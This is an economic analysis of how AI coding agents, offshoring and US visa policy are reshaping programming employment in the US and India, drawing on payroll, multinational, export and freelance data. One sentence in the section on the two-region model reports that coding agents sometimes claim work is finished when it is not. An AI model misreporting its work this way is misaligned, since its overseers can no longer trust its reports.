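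A shortage of senior engineers isn't inevitable. Employers can start training people again when experienced staff become expensive, although the results would take years. Beginners may also learn by working on their own projects that would once have needed a whole team. And if agents can do senior engineers' work by the late 2030s, the industry won't need as many of them. A shortage would be most likely if agents stalled at roughly their present level, good enough to replace beginners but still in need of expert supervision.

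Companies that make regulated software might run short of qualified people sooner. Aircraft software, for example, needs independent checks by people who have learned to find faults.

### Which theories fit

None of the theories about automation and skill fits the data completely:

| Theory | Prediction | Data so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over beginners' expert task (Autor and Thompson) | Entry-level pay falls and newcomers enter | Base pay is steady and fewer beginners enter |
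| AI takes over senior engineers' easy tasks (Autor and Thompson) | Their pay rises | Their employment has risen, but base pay shows little change |
| AI works on its own (Ide and Talamàs) | The most knowledgeable gain most | They have gained in employment, but not clearly in pay |
| Cheaper software doesn't raise demand enough | Total programming employment falls | Total developer employment was still growing in 2025 |

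Slow-moving pay could reconcile some of these findings. Employers rarely cut salaries, even for new recruits, so if beginners' work becomes less valuable, they may hire fewer beginners instead. People without traditional training would then be unable to compete by accepting lower pay. The entry that Autor and Thompson predict might come later, or through smaller firms and start-ups that the ADP sample largely misses.

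Their assumption that employers can't split up a job may matter more. Software companies have always divided the work, giving routine fixes to juniors and design to seniors. When an agent takes over the routine fixes, it can remove the whole junior job, and the remaining work requires judgment that a beginner doesn't have yet. It then becomes harder to get hired as a programmer, even though building a program is easier.

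## Skilled jobs that US companies have moved abroad

US payroll data can't show whether young American programmers are losing work to other countries as well as to AI. Data on where multinationals employ people are more useful because they cover jobs both in the US and abroad.

Offshoring also tests Brethorst's argument. If knowing a field protects people better than knowing how to code, jobs that depend on knowledge of a field should have stayed in the US while ordinary programming jobs moved abroad.

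### What makes a job movable

In *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (2007), the Princeton economist Blinder argued that a worker's skill has little to do with whether an employer can move the job abroad. He divided services into personal and impersonal ones. A service is impersonal if people can deliver it electronically over long distances with little or no loss of quality. Taxi drivers and surgeons provide personal services, while data entry clerks and programmers provide impersonal ones.

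Blinder scored 817 occupations on how easily employers could move the work abroad. Jobs scored low if they tied the worker to a particular place in the US or required meeting customers in person. The scores only rank the jobs, so a score of 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the job will move.

| Occupation | Score |
|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 100 |
| Data entry clerks | 100 |
| Medical transcriptionists | 95 |
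| Billing clerks | 90 |
| Lawyers, judges and farmers | 25 or below |

Blinder gave programmers and data entry clerks the same top score for how easily their jobs could be moved abroad, although programmers need far more training. Across all the occupations, Blinder found little or no correlation between this score and workers' education or pay.

Blinder assigned the scores using his own judgment, partly because mechanical methods gave odd answers. One method, based on how geographically concentrated each occupation was, rated lawyers as highly tradable and data entry clerks as almost impossible to move. But a later survey by Blinder and Alan Krueger, *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, supported the main argument. Workers with more education held jobs that were somewhat easier to offshore, and routine work was no easier to offshore than other work.

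Blinder's criteria don't include knowledge of a field. Billing clerks are near the top of the ranking, and Blinder noted that employers had already sent some American medical transcription, health records work and insurance claims abroad. The people who took over that work had to learn how American health care handles paperwork. So by 2007, employers were already teaching people on other continents some of the codified knowledge in one of Brethorst's example fields.

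### How the forecast turned out

Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of US jobs were offshorable or would become so within a decade or two, but expected far fewer to move abroad. *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (Ozimek, 2019) compared Blinder's offshorability scores with about ten years of job growth in 414 occupations. The most offshorable occupations had grown no faster or slower than the least offshorable.

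Working from home, however, had grown most in the jobs that Blinder considered easiest to move. Ozimek concluded that companies had used better communications to hire remote workers within the US instead of abroad. Ozimek wrote the report for Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers that benefits from remote work.

Offshoring could have slowed the growth of US programming jobs even though that growth was steady. Demand for software was rising quickly, so companies could have added programmers at home and abroad while adding fewer at home than they would have without offshoring. Remote work was also still rare. Only 5.2% of employed Americans worked at home in 2017, and many companies didn't run whole departments remotely until the pandemic. Companies that have learned to manage remote programmers in the US have already solved part of the problem of managing programmers in India.

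### Growth abroad since 2019

*American Companies Are Offshoring High-Paying, Remote-Friendly Jobs* (2025) covers the pandemic and the years after it. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, produced the analysis with economists at the Upjohn Institute and the University of Minnesota. They used professional online profiles to estimate where US-based companies with more than 50 employees had staff, and counted subsidiaries as part of their parent company.

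| Growth in staff, 2019 to 2024 | Abroad | In the US |
|---|---|---|
| All staff of US multinationals | 32% | 16.7% |
| Roles suited to remote work | 49% | 34% |
| Other roles | 29% | 29% |
| Roles where hiring abroad saves more | 136.9% | 108.0% |
| Roles where hiring abroad saves less | 124.7% | 109.3% |

The first row compares total staff. The other rows are averages that probably weight small and large groups of workers equally, since all their US figures are far above 16.7%. They are useful for comparing growth abroad with growth at home, but not for counting jobs.

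These companies added more jobs in the US than abroad, even though their workforce abroad grew faster. The growth rates imply that about 28% of their staff worked abroad in 2019. For every 100 employees they had that year, they added about nine abroad and 12 in the US.

The remote-work comparison fits Blinder's theory well. The number of staff abroad grew 15 percentage points more than the number at home in jobs that people could do remotely, and there was no gap in other jobs. However, Revelio classified roles by the share of recent job advertisements that offered remote work, so some roles may count as remote-friendly because companies had already spread them across several countries.

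The number of software engineers abroad grew by 77.6%, one of the largest increases for any role. The number of economists grew by 87.9%, data scientists by 73.5% and information security staff by 62.1%. Revelio gives no comparable US figures for these roles, so it's unclear how much faster engineering grew abroad than in the US.

### Pay gaps and timing

Lower pay abroad explains part of the pattern. Revelio estimates that for every 10% by which foreign pay fell below US pay for the same role, staff abroad grew about 13 percentage points faster than staff at home. This rate can't hold for very large pay gaps. It would imply that staff in a country with 70% lower pay grew 92 points faster than staff at home, but US multinationals' staff in India grew by 62.6%, only 46 points faster.

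Companies also hire abroad for reasons other than cheap labour. Even in roles where hiring abroad saved less, the number of staff abroad grew about 15 percentage points more than the number at home. Employment grew by 28% in Germany and 26% in Canada, well above the US rate. It grew fastest in Pakistan and India, which have many English-speaking engineers as well as low wages, so it is hard to separate the effect of pay from the effect of available skills.

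The timing makes AI an unlikely cause of most of this growth. The share of staff abroad rose steadily from about 27% in 2017 until early 2022, then more slowly from the middle of that year, several months before ChatGPT's release. The data ends in 2024, before coding agents were widely used, so it can't show whether agents have since led companies to move work back to the US or made foreign teams more attractive.

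The slowdown is also weak evidence against offshoring as the cause of the fall in young American developers' employment. If companies had been replacing those developers with staff abroad, the foreign share should have risen faster after 2022. But the total covers every occupation and age group, so a slump in foreign hiring for other jobs could hide a large shift of junior programming jobs abroad.

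### What the profiles miss

People in some countries and professions are more likely than others to put their careers online. Revelio adjusts for this, but if the adjustment doesn't keep up with the spread of online profiles in Pakistan or India, its data will exaggerate growth there.

The data also don't separate jobs moved abroad from jobs added to serve foreign customers. A company that closes a team in Seattle and hires its replacement in Hyderabad has moved jobs, but one that opens an office in Madrid to serve Spanish customers may not have taken work from anybody in the US. Revelio acknowledges both motives but doesn't estimate how much of the growth abroad came from each.

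Work that companies send to outside suppliers is even harder to track. If a US bank hires Infosys, an Indian company, the programmers in India aren't counted as the bank's employees. But Cognizant, a supplier with headquarters in New Jersey and most of its staff in India, counts as a US multinational. When an American customer hires Cognizant, any job growth is counted under IT consulting, whatever industry the customer is in.

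### Official figures on multinationals

US multinationals must answer the government's surveys (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *Visual Essay*, 2025), so the official figures avoid the problems with online profiles. In 2023, these companies employed 29.9 million people in the US and 14.0 million at majority-owned businesses abroad, according to the Bureau's *Activities of U.S. Multinational Enterprises, 2023* (2025). Employment fell by 0.8% in the US that year and grew by 0.2% abroad. Their largest foreign workforce was in India, followed by Mexico and the UK.

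The foreign share was 31.9%, close to Revelio's estimate of just over 30%. It was only slightly higher than the 31.7% of 2022, which fits the slowdown in Revelio's data.

Those totals include factory workers and shop assistants, who greatly outnumber programmers. Spending on research and development is a better measure of skilled work, and it includes much software work. In 2023, it grew by about 10% abroad, from $74.1 billion to $81.7 billion, and by 7% in the US, from $445.2 billion to $476.6 billion. Skilled work may therefore have kept moving abroad while the overall share of staff there barely changed, but the shift was small, and about 85% of the spending was still in the US.

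### Whether jobs abroad replace jobs at home

A company that hires abroad can become more competitive and hire more people at home. Kovak, Oldenski and Sly (2021), in *The Labor Market Effects of Offshoring by U.S. Multinational Firms*, estimated that when a multinational increases its foreign staff by 10%, its US employment rises by 1.3%. For a company with 10,000 employees in the US and 4,000 abroad, adding 400 foreign jobs would mean about 130 more US jobs.

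When multinationals moved stages of their own production abroad, companies in the same industry that operated only in the US cut jobs. US employment also grew less at multinationals that opened new foreign businesses than at those that expanded existing ones. The overall effect on employment in an industry or region was therefore smaller than the effect at the multinational.

The new American jobs may also go to different people. A company that moves its testing team to Bengaluru might hire more product managers and salespeople in Chicago, which doesn't help the testers it laid off. *Do multinational firms export jobs?* (Oldenski, 2019) found that less educated workers and those doing routine tasks were more likely to lose jobs or pay because of offshoring, while highly educated workers gained.

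Software engineers probably can't rely on that pattern any more. It comes from a period when offshoring mostly affected manufacturing and basic services, and highly educated Americans often managed or designed the work that moved. The fastest-growing foreign roles in Revelio's data now include design and analysis jobs. Senior engineers who direct teams abroad could still gain, but young graduates who would have started their careers on those teams probably wouldn't.

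### Whether domain expertise keeps work at home

Revelio's industry figures offer a rough test of Brethorst's argument. In technology, IT consulting and business consulting, US staff grew by as much as 30% to 40%, and staff abroad grew by about 20 percentage points more. In real estate, staff grew at the same rate in the US and abroad. Aerospace and defence was one of the few industries where staff grew faster in the US.

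US security rules are a simpler explanation than domain expertise for why aerospace software jobs stay in the US, although the work does need people who understand aircraft. Giving a foreign engineer technical data about a military system counts as an export and usually needs a licence. Classified work needs a security clearance, which foreigners generally can't get. These rules would keep work on a fighter jet's parts database in the US even if the database took little expertise to build.

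Security rules give companies more freedom to move software work abroad when it is for civil aircraft. Boeing has a large engineering centre in Bengaluru, and DO-178C, which sets objectives for aircraft software, does not require companies to write it in a particular country. Comparing civil and military software teams at the same companies would help separate the effects of security rules from those of expertise, but Revelio reports aerospace and defence as one industry.

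US companies have moved business consulting abroad, which is evidence against Brethorst because consultants are paid for what they know about other people's industries. Banks have also moved specialised work abroad. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs have large global capability centres in India, which are offices that a multinational owns and staffs abroad to do its own technical and professional work. Staff there work on risk models and trading systems as well as routine processing. Regulators hold a bank responsible for its software wherever its programmers work, so it has reason to supervise them closely but not necessarily to keep them in New York.

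Some knowledge depends on place. Revelio notes that clients may prefer consultants who know the local language and customs, so knowledge of Spanish business could create jobs in Madrid, and knowledge of American business could keep some in Chicago. An engineer who sits with a trucking firm's dispatchers can learn its unwritten exceptions, which would be harder to do from Hyderabad.

In that case, being there protects the worker as much as knowing trucking does. A dispatcher with 20 years' experience who works only by phone and shared screen could also lose the job to somebody abroad. An engineer who takes Brethorst's advice and learns an industry would be safer from offshoring in a job with regular contact with the software's users than in one that mainly requires knowing the rules.

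### Visas and the location of work

Companies can also bring skilled foreigners to the US, and the government has been making that harder. Many foreign programmers start on an H-1B, a visa that generally allows up to six years of work. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B petitions. After 20 states sued, a federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026, as CBS News reported in *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026).

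In July, an appeals court refused to reinstate the $100,000 H-1B visa fee because the government hadn't shown that it was likely to prove its legal authority (Mehta, 2026, *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*). Trump nevertheless extended the fee order to September 21, 2027. *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (The New Indian Express, 2026) adds that a separate order calls for more scrutiny of employers accused of laying off Americans while using H-1B workers. Court orders were still blocking the fee in October.

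That month, the government also restricted the main route from a temporary work visa to permanent residence. To sponsor a worker, an employer usually needs the Labor Department to certify that no qualified American is available for the job. On October 8, the department stopped accepting or processing applications from Microsoft, Adobe, Cognizant, Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services, Wipro, HCL and Capgemini, Reuters reported in *US suspends Microsoft, major IT firms from key green card program* (2026).

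Officials alleged fraud, but KSL's *The skilled foreign tech workers' green card program under attack from Trump* notes that Vice President JD Vance cited no specific evidence when he accused companies of using the programme to replace Americans. Meta, Amazon and Google can still apply, and the suspension doesn't appear to affect current H-1B holders directly.

The suspension may have little effect on Indian suppliers. Nambiar (2026) writes in *Make India the HQ of global infotech calls* that Indian IT companies received fewer than 1,400 of the previous year's 117,849 certifications. Nambiar has worked in that industry for more than three decades and has an interest in playing down the damage. The count also leaves out Microsoft and Adobe, so the suspension covers more people than the count includes.

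These policies are meant to save jobs for Americans, but programming is one of the occupations where they are least likely to do so. A programmer who can't get a visa can do much the same job from Bengaluru, usually for less pay, whereas a surgeon in Delhi can't operate on patients in Ohio. The economist Chad Sparber told Reuters that foreign workers kept out of the country will "certainly compete with Americans by working abroad".

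The economist Britta Glennon found that after the annual limit on H-1B visas fell in 2004, multinationals that depended more on the visas increased their foreign staff more than others did, particularly in China, India and Canada.

Suppliers such as Infosys may respond differently because they use some H-1B workers in the US to meet customers, collect requirements and pass them to programmers in India. Without those workers, a supplier has to hire more Americans for the same role or manage the project from further away, which could make some offshoring less attractive. Large IT outsourcing firms have cut their H-1B registrations by 92%, according to PTI's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026). This could create jobs for Americans if the firms hire replacements in the US, but not if they do more of the work in India instead.

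## Whether AI replaces offshore programmers or makes them more useful

An American company that can't get a visa for a programmer can employ that person in Bengaluru instead, or it can give the work to a coding agent. Agents could take over the routine programming that companies used to send abroad, leaving fewer jobs there. But agents could also make distant teams easier to work with, which would move more skilled work out of the US.

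### How agents change the cost of working abroad

Companies have often sent well-defined tasks abroad, because a manager ten time zones away can describe them in writing and check the result. AI agents are good at the same tasks. Other work stayed at home because it needed constant conversation or close knowledge of the company's own systems, and agents can help with both. Raymond and Dillon suggest that AI could help remote developers work across time zones and learn a company's private code. An engineer in Hyderabad who once waited overnight for an explanation from Seattle can now ask the agent. *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025), a World Bank study of the Philippines and Uzbekistan, gives the simpler example of chatbots that help people write emails in a second language.

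A hypothetical example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a software fix takes a programmer one day, which costs $400 in the US and $100 in India, and sending the work abroad adds $60 for management and misunderstandings. With an agent, the programmer spends a quarter of a day on the fix, and the computing costs $30 in either country.

| Cost of one fix | US | India | Saving from offshoring |
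|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | $400 | $160 | $240 |
| With agents | $130 | $115 | $15 |
| With agents that also cut the $60 to $20 | $130 | $75 | $55 |

Even in the last row, offshoring saves much less than it used to, because there is less labour to save money on. But the Indian team's price has fallen by more than half, so customers may order more fixes. They would have to order four times as many to keep the same programmers busy.

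Raymond and Dillon come closest to testing which effect is stronger. They studied 5,414 multinationals that already paid GitHub to store their code. GitHub had scheduled contract reviews with these firms before it began selling Copilot to businesses in January 2023. Each review brought together the firm's lawyers, security staff and buyers, so it was an easy time to add Copilot. A year after its review, a firm was about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs. Raymond and Dillon use this difference in timing to estimate that adoption cut quarterly technical hiring by 29% at firms that adopted because of the review.

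The multinationals that adopted AI showed no sign of shifting hiring from their home countries to India. If anything, their hiring slowed more in India, as it would if AI were replacing routine offshore work, though the difference may be due to chance. The data end in June 2025, before companies could buy the business versions of Claude Code and Cursor. They also cover only the multinationals' own employees, so they exclude changes in outsourcing, such as a bank cancelling a contract with Infosys or signing a bigger one.

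### A model with two regions

Ide and Talamas (2025), in *The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work*, extend their model of "workers", who do routine jobs, and "solvers", who help when workers get stuck, to a richer and a poorer region. Before AI, the richer region specialises in solving problems and the poorer one in routine work. All the computing power that runs the AI agents is in the richer region.

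The effect on trade depends on how much the agents know. Suppose each solver can support four workers, and the US has 200 solvers and 400 workers. Its solvers can support 800 workers in all, so they also help 400 workers in India. The next table adds different numbers of agents, all running on American computers:

| Agents added in the US | Indian workers whom American solvers can support | What happens in India |
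|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | All 400 people do routine work |
| 300 that know as much as a worker | 100 | 60 people become solvers for another 240 |
| 500 that know as much as a worker | 0 | 100 people become solvers, and 25 of them help American agents |
| 50 that know as much as a solver | 600 | American solvers could support another 200 routine workers |

With basic agents, the US has more routine workers, human and artificial, so American problem-solvers have less time to help routine workers in India. The most knowledgeable Indian workers become problem-solvers instead. With enough basic agents, India starts exporting problem-solving to the US, where previously the US exported it to India. Advanced agents reinforce the earlier pattern because they add to the American supply of problem-solvers, who need routine workers to support.

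The example leaves out wages and holds the number of workers per solver fixed, while in the full model people change jobs as pay changes. It also assumes there is always more work to do. If American companies had a limited number of programs to write, advanced agents might also do the routine jobs, and the 200 extra Indian workers would have no work.

Today's coding agents don't fit neatly into the model's basic or advanced category. They know more about programming than most new graduates, but they sometimes report work as finished when it isn't, so they need closer supervision than the model's workers. They are also improving quickly, so an Indian engineer who became a solver because agents were basic could face competition from advanced ones a few years later.

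### Why the location of computing power matters

In the model, agents add to the richer region's workforce because the computers are there. If the 300 basic agents ran in India instead, American solvers would still have spare capacity to help 400 workers there, and the old pattern would continue. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?*, published by the business school where Ide and Talamas work, stresses that data centres are concentrated in rich countries, especially the US.

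India's income from software also depends on who gets paid for the agents. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) describes an accounting firm that uses a foreign AI agent to serve local customers, so part of what those customers pay goes abroad. An Indian software supplier that uses a foreign agent also sends part of its revenue abroad, though its customers are foreign too. Suppose it used to bill $100 for a project done entirely by its staff. With an agent, it bills $80 and pays $20 of that to an American AI company. India's exports from the project fall by 20%, but the amount that stays in India falls by 40%, to $60. Running the agent in a Mumbai data centre would keep some of the $20 in the country, but the model's owner would still charge for its use.

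Ide and Talamas find that banning autonomous agents only in the poorer region does little for less skilled workers and harms the region's most knowledgeable people. A worldwide restriction would shift more of AI's benefits to less skilled workers, but rich countries would have to take part.

### What India sells abroad

India is the best place to look for these effects. According to the bank ING, the country has more than half of the global outsourcing industry, and its software exports support about 5.8 million workers.

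A fall in that number would barely show up in national employment figures. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, calculate that office and knowledge work accounts for 14% of employment in India, compared with 61% in the US. They also note that current data are too thin to compare AI's effects on jobs and wages across countries. Trade and company figures are more useful for India's software industry.

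The Reserve Bank of India estimated the country's software-services exports at $204.7 billion in the year to March 2025, up 7.3%. Its estimate for the following year was $221.4 billion, up 8.2%, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26* (2026). Companies that answered the later survey accounted for about 89% of these exports. The totals exclude sales by Indian companies' foreign subsidiaries.

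| Exports | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT services | $131.3 billion | $147.0 billion | +12% |
| Software products | $6.8 billion | $6.4 billion | −6% |
| Engineering services | $10.8 billion | $12.0 billion | +11% |
| Back-office work | $55.8 billion | $56.0 billion | Under 1% |

IT services, which include most programming for foreign customers, produced nearly all the growth. Back-office work, such as customer support and invoice processing, hardly grew. This may be an early sign of replacement, since language models can do a lot of that work, but India's competition with countries such as the Philippines could also explain it.

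The split counts somewhat against the idea that knowing a field protects people better than knowing how to code. Back-office staff learn other countries' billing and insurance rules, yet demand for their work grew far less than demand for programming. Bjurman Bergman and Wang list clinical coding, one of Brethorst's examples, among the tasks that outsourcing firms now automate. But back-office jobs mostly involve applying known rules, so the figures are weak evidence about people who have to judge unusual cases.

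Immigration policy may already be changing how Indian companies serve their customers. Their work at customers' premises abroad fell from about $19.0 billion to $18.4 billion, while local sales by their foreign subsidiaries rose from $13.9 billion to $17.9 billion. This is what would happen if suppliers hired Americans instead of bringing in staff on visas. But the $100,000 visa fee took effect halfway through the year, so most of the change may have come before it.

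### Suppliers and capability centres

India's large suppliers have grown more slowly than the country's exports. The Reserve Bank's balance-of-payments figures, a separate series from its survey, show exports rising by $23.1 billion (12.8%) to $203.7 billion. Revenue at the ten largest listed suppliers rose by only $3.2 billion (3.6%) to $93.3 billion, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026).

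AI can't be the main cause of this. The ten suppliers' revenue was equal to 71.9% of exports in the year to March 2018, and that percentage has fallen ever since, to 45.8% in the latest year. The decline began more than four years before ChatGPT's release.

Global capability centres are a more likely cause. When a multinational moves work from Infosys to its own Indian office, the work still counts as an export but no longer adds to a supplier's revenue. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, counted more than 1,700 centres with about 1.9 million staff in the year to March 2024. It put their revenue at about $65 billion, up from about $40 billion five years earlier. The centres don't account for the whole gap, because the list of ten also leaves out smaller Indian suppliers and the Indian offices of foreign suppliers such as Cognizant.

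Agents could speed up the move to capability centres. A company that once needed a supplier's 200 programmers might manage with 50 of its own, and a team of 50 is easier to recruit and run. Agents also make people who know the company's systems and can tell when a change will break them more valuable. Raymond and Dillon found that companies that adopted Copilot made about 13% fewer outside hires for experienced software engineering jobs, while the number they filled from within didn't change. A capability centre keeps knowledge of the systems inside the company, whereas much of it leaves with the supplier's staff when an outsourcing contract ends.

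The centres make export figures harder to interpret because they usually charge their parent companies for their costs plus a margin. If a centre gives its engineers a 10% raise, India's exports go up even if the engineers produce no more software.

### Rising exports and fewer graduates

Employment at the suppliers has been weaker than revenue. Myers and Mozur report that Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), one of India's largest employers, has shrunk to 580,000 people, more than 20,000 below its 2022 peak. In July 2025, the company announced about 12,000 job cuts, mostly among middle and senior managers. These cuts are hard to reconcile with the simple view that AI replaces beginners first.

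Graduate recruitment fell much more sharply. Infosys hired about 50,000 graduates in the year to March 2023 and about 12,000 the year after.

Hiring can fall this fast even if a company shrinks only slightly. Suppose a supplier has 1,000 staff and 15% leave each year. It has to hire 150 people to stay the same size. If only 12% leave and the company shrinks by 4%, it needs to hire only 80, so hiring falls by 47%. People tend to stay in their jobs when other employers aren't recruiting, so a slowdown at a few companies can reduce hiring across the industry.

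Revenue can rise at the same time if the remaining staff do more expensive work. Suppose the supplier's 1,000 staff are 600 juniors, who each bring in $30,000 a year, and 400 seniors, who each bring in $60,000. It then cuts the juniors to 500 and increases the seniors to 460:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 600 | 500 |
| Seniors | 400 | 460 |
| Total staff | 1,000 | 960 |
| Revenue | $42.0 million | $42.6 million |

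AI could reduce hiring at the big suppliers by doing juniors' work, but so could customers who ask for more complicated projects or move simple ones to their own capability centres. Graduates who would once have joined Infosys may now start at a bank's office in Bengaluru and count as the bank's employees. So a fall in hiring at the big suppliers doesn't show how many graduates in India found programming jobs.

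The timing also points to causes other than AI. Infosys cut its graduate intake before today's coding agents existed and just after hiring heavily during the pandemic boom. Companies elsewhere were cutting back too. Raymond and Dillon found that technical hiring at the multinationals they studied began to fall in March 2022, ten months before Copilot went on sale to businesses. At firms that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7% of staff in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024. Rising US interest rates are one plausible reason.

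AI may still explain why hiring hasn't recovered. To find out, researchers would need to compare Indian teams that adopted agents at different times for reasons unrelated to their workload, as Raymond and Dillon did with Copilot.

### Contracts and prices

Who benefits when an agent saves time depends on the terms of the contract. Suppose a supplier charges $50,000 a year for each of 100 engineers, and 70 could do the same work with agents. If the customer pays for engineers' time, cutting the team to 70 reduces the supplier's revenue by $1.5 million a year, so the supplier has little reason to do it. If the customer pays a fixed price for the work, the supplier keeps the saving until the contract ends.

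A customer who expects AI agents to keep improving has a good reason to avoid a five-year contract at today's price. A one-year contract lets the customer ask for a discount after each improvement. Suppliers might accept lower prices in return for more work, but shorter contracts make it riskier to train staff for a particular customer.

Customers can also pay per result, such as for each insurance claim processed. Bjurman Bergman and Wang describe a shift towards "services as software", in which AI agents deliver a complete outcome. The supplier then has an incentive to use as few people as possible, but it bears the cost when an AI agent gets a claim wrong. This favours suppliers that know enough about insurance to catch the mistakes.

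Long contracts could make exports a slow indicator of AI's effects. Work agreed in 2023 may still appear in the 2026 figures at the old price, even if the customer plans to replace half of it. Prices can also hide changes in the amount of work. If suppliers did 10% more work and charged 10% less per unit of work, export revenue would fall by 1%, which would look like stagnation.

### Freelancers

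Customers can stop hiring freelancers immediately, so AI's effects should appear earlier on websites such as Upwork and Fiverr. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) examined the spending of thousands of companies that had bought work through freelance sites before ChatGPT's release. The companies all use Ramp, the payments platform where Stevens works.

Freelance sites' share of the companies' spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. OpenAI's and Anthropic's share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the companies that used freelance sites in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

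Stevens estimates that the companies most dependent on freelancers spent only three cents more on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance spending. The next most dependent group spent 30 cents more. If AI really did all the freelancers' work for three cents on the dollar, low wages abroad would do little to protect offshore programmers.

But the three-cent figure is probably too low. It comes from companies that put at least 75% of their spending into freelance sites in early 2022, when the average was under 1%. A start-up like that would probably have been spending on many other things by 2025, so its freelance share would have fallen even without AI. Stevens also notes that these companies' freelance spending was already unusually high in late 2021, and that the records can't show the cost of engineers who build and maintain AI tools in-house.

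The study doesn't show whether the lost work was programming or whether the freelancers were abroad, because Ramp's records include the website a company paid but not the task or the worker's country. Toptal and some other sites supply many developers, but MarketerHire supplies marketers, and Upwork offers almost every kind of office work.

Stevens cites work by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, who found large falls in job posts for tasks exposed to AI, including coding, writing and making images. In other research Stevens reviews, demand for writing and translation fell by 20–50%, while demand for chatbot development and machine-learning programming held steady or grew. One study found that ChatGPT helped freelancers move into programming from other work.

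That last finding is a rare sign that newcomers are entering the field, as Autor and Thompson expect when AI does the expert part of a job. But if more people compete for fewer coding tasks, the newcomers may not earn much. Freelance tasks also tend to be small and come with full instructions, so they are easier to hand to an AI agent than most of the work a bank sends to its office in Bengaluru.

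### Optimists and pessimists

The ING economist Deepali Bhargava thinks fears for India and the Philippines are premature, according to Business Standard's *India's outsourcing industry holds ground as AI reshapes jobs, says ING* (2026). India's digitally delivered services exports have grown 45% since 2022, compared with 32% worldwide. Software exports have risen from 3.3% of India's GDP before the pandemic to about 5.2%. Bhargava sees growth moving from data entry and customer support to analytics, software development and engineering design, and concludes that AI is changing what companies outsource without reducing demand for outsourcing.

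The growth in exports since 2022 is good evidence that AI hasn't yet caused a collapse. Their share of GDP is less convincing evidence because foreign customers mostly pay in dollars, so the same sales are worth more relative to India's economy when the rupee falls. Exports could also keep growing for some time while suppliers employ fewer people and pay more to American AI companies.

Pessimists expect the damage to come later. Myers and Mozur warn that AI could replace hundreds of thousands of office workers and that India could suffer most. They quote Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, who is surprised that companies haven't adopted cheaper tools faster but thinks "it will" happen. Bjurman Bergman and Wang take the share prices of large call-centre and back-office companies as a sign that investors expect AI to affect these companies profoundly. But share prices reflect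 expected profits, which can fall when a supplier cuts its prices, even if it loses no work.

In Bjurman Bergman and Wang's interviews, most firms in the Philippines and Uzbekistan said job losses had so far been modest and mainly among junior and less skilled staff. They generally saw AI as a colleague or a coach. The interviews may understate the losses, because industry bodies helped arrange the data collection and managers have reason to sound confident about their own businesses. Software firms seemed better placed than call centres because they can build and sell AI tools.

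The optimists' case depends on how many people can make the same move. *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025), from the Indian government's think tank NITI Aayog, counts more than nine million technology and customer-service workers in India and calls for a national programme to retrain them. It warns that the technology sector could lose jobs by 2031 if the country makes the wrong choices. Growth in risk-analysis exports doesn't by itself qualify call-centre workers to do that work. Bjurman Bergman and Wang note that outsourcing customers increasingly expect suppliers to know their industry as well as provide skilled staff. Suppliers have usually taught graduates this knowledge on the routine projects that agents are now learning to do.
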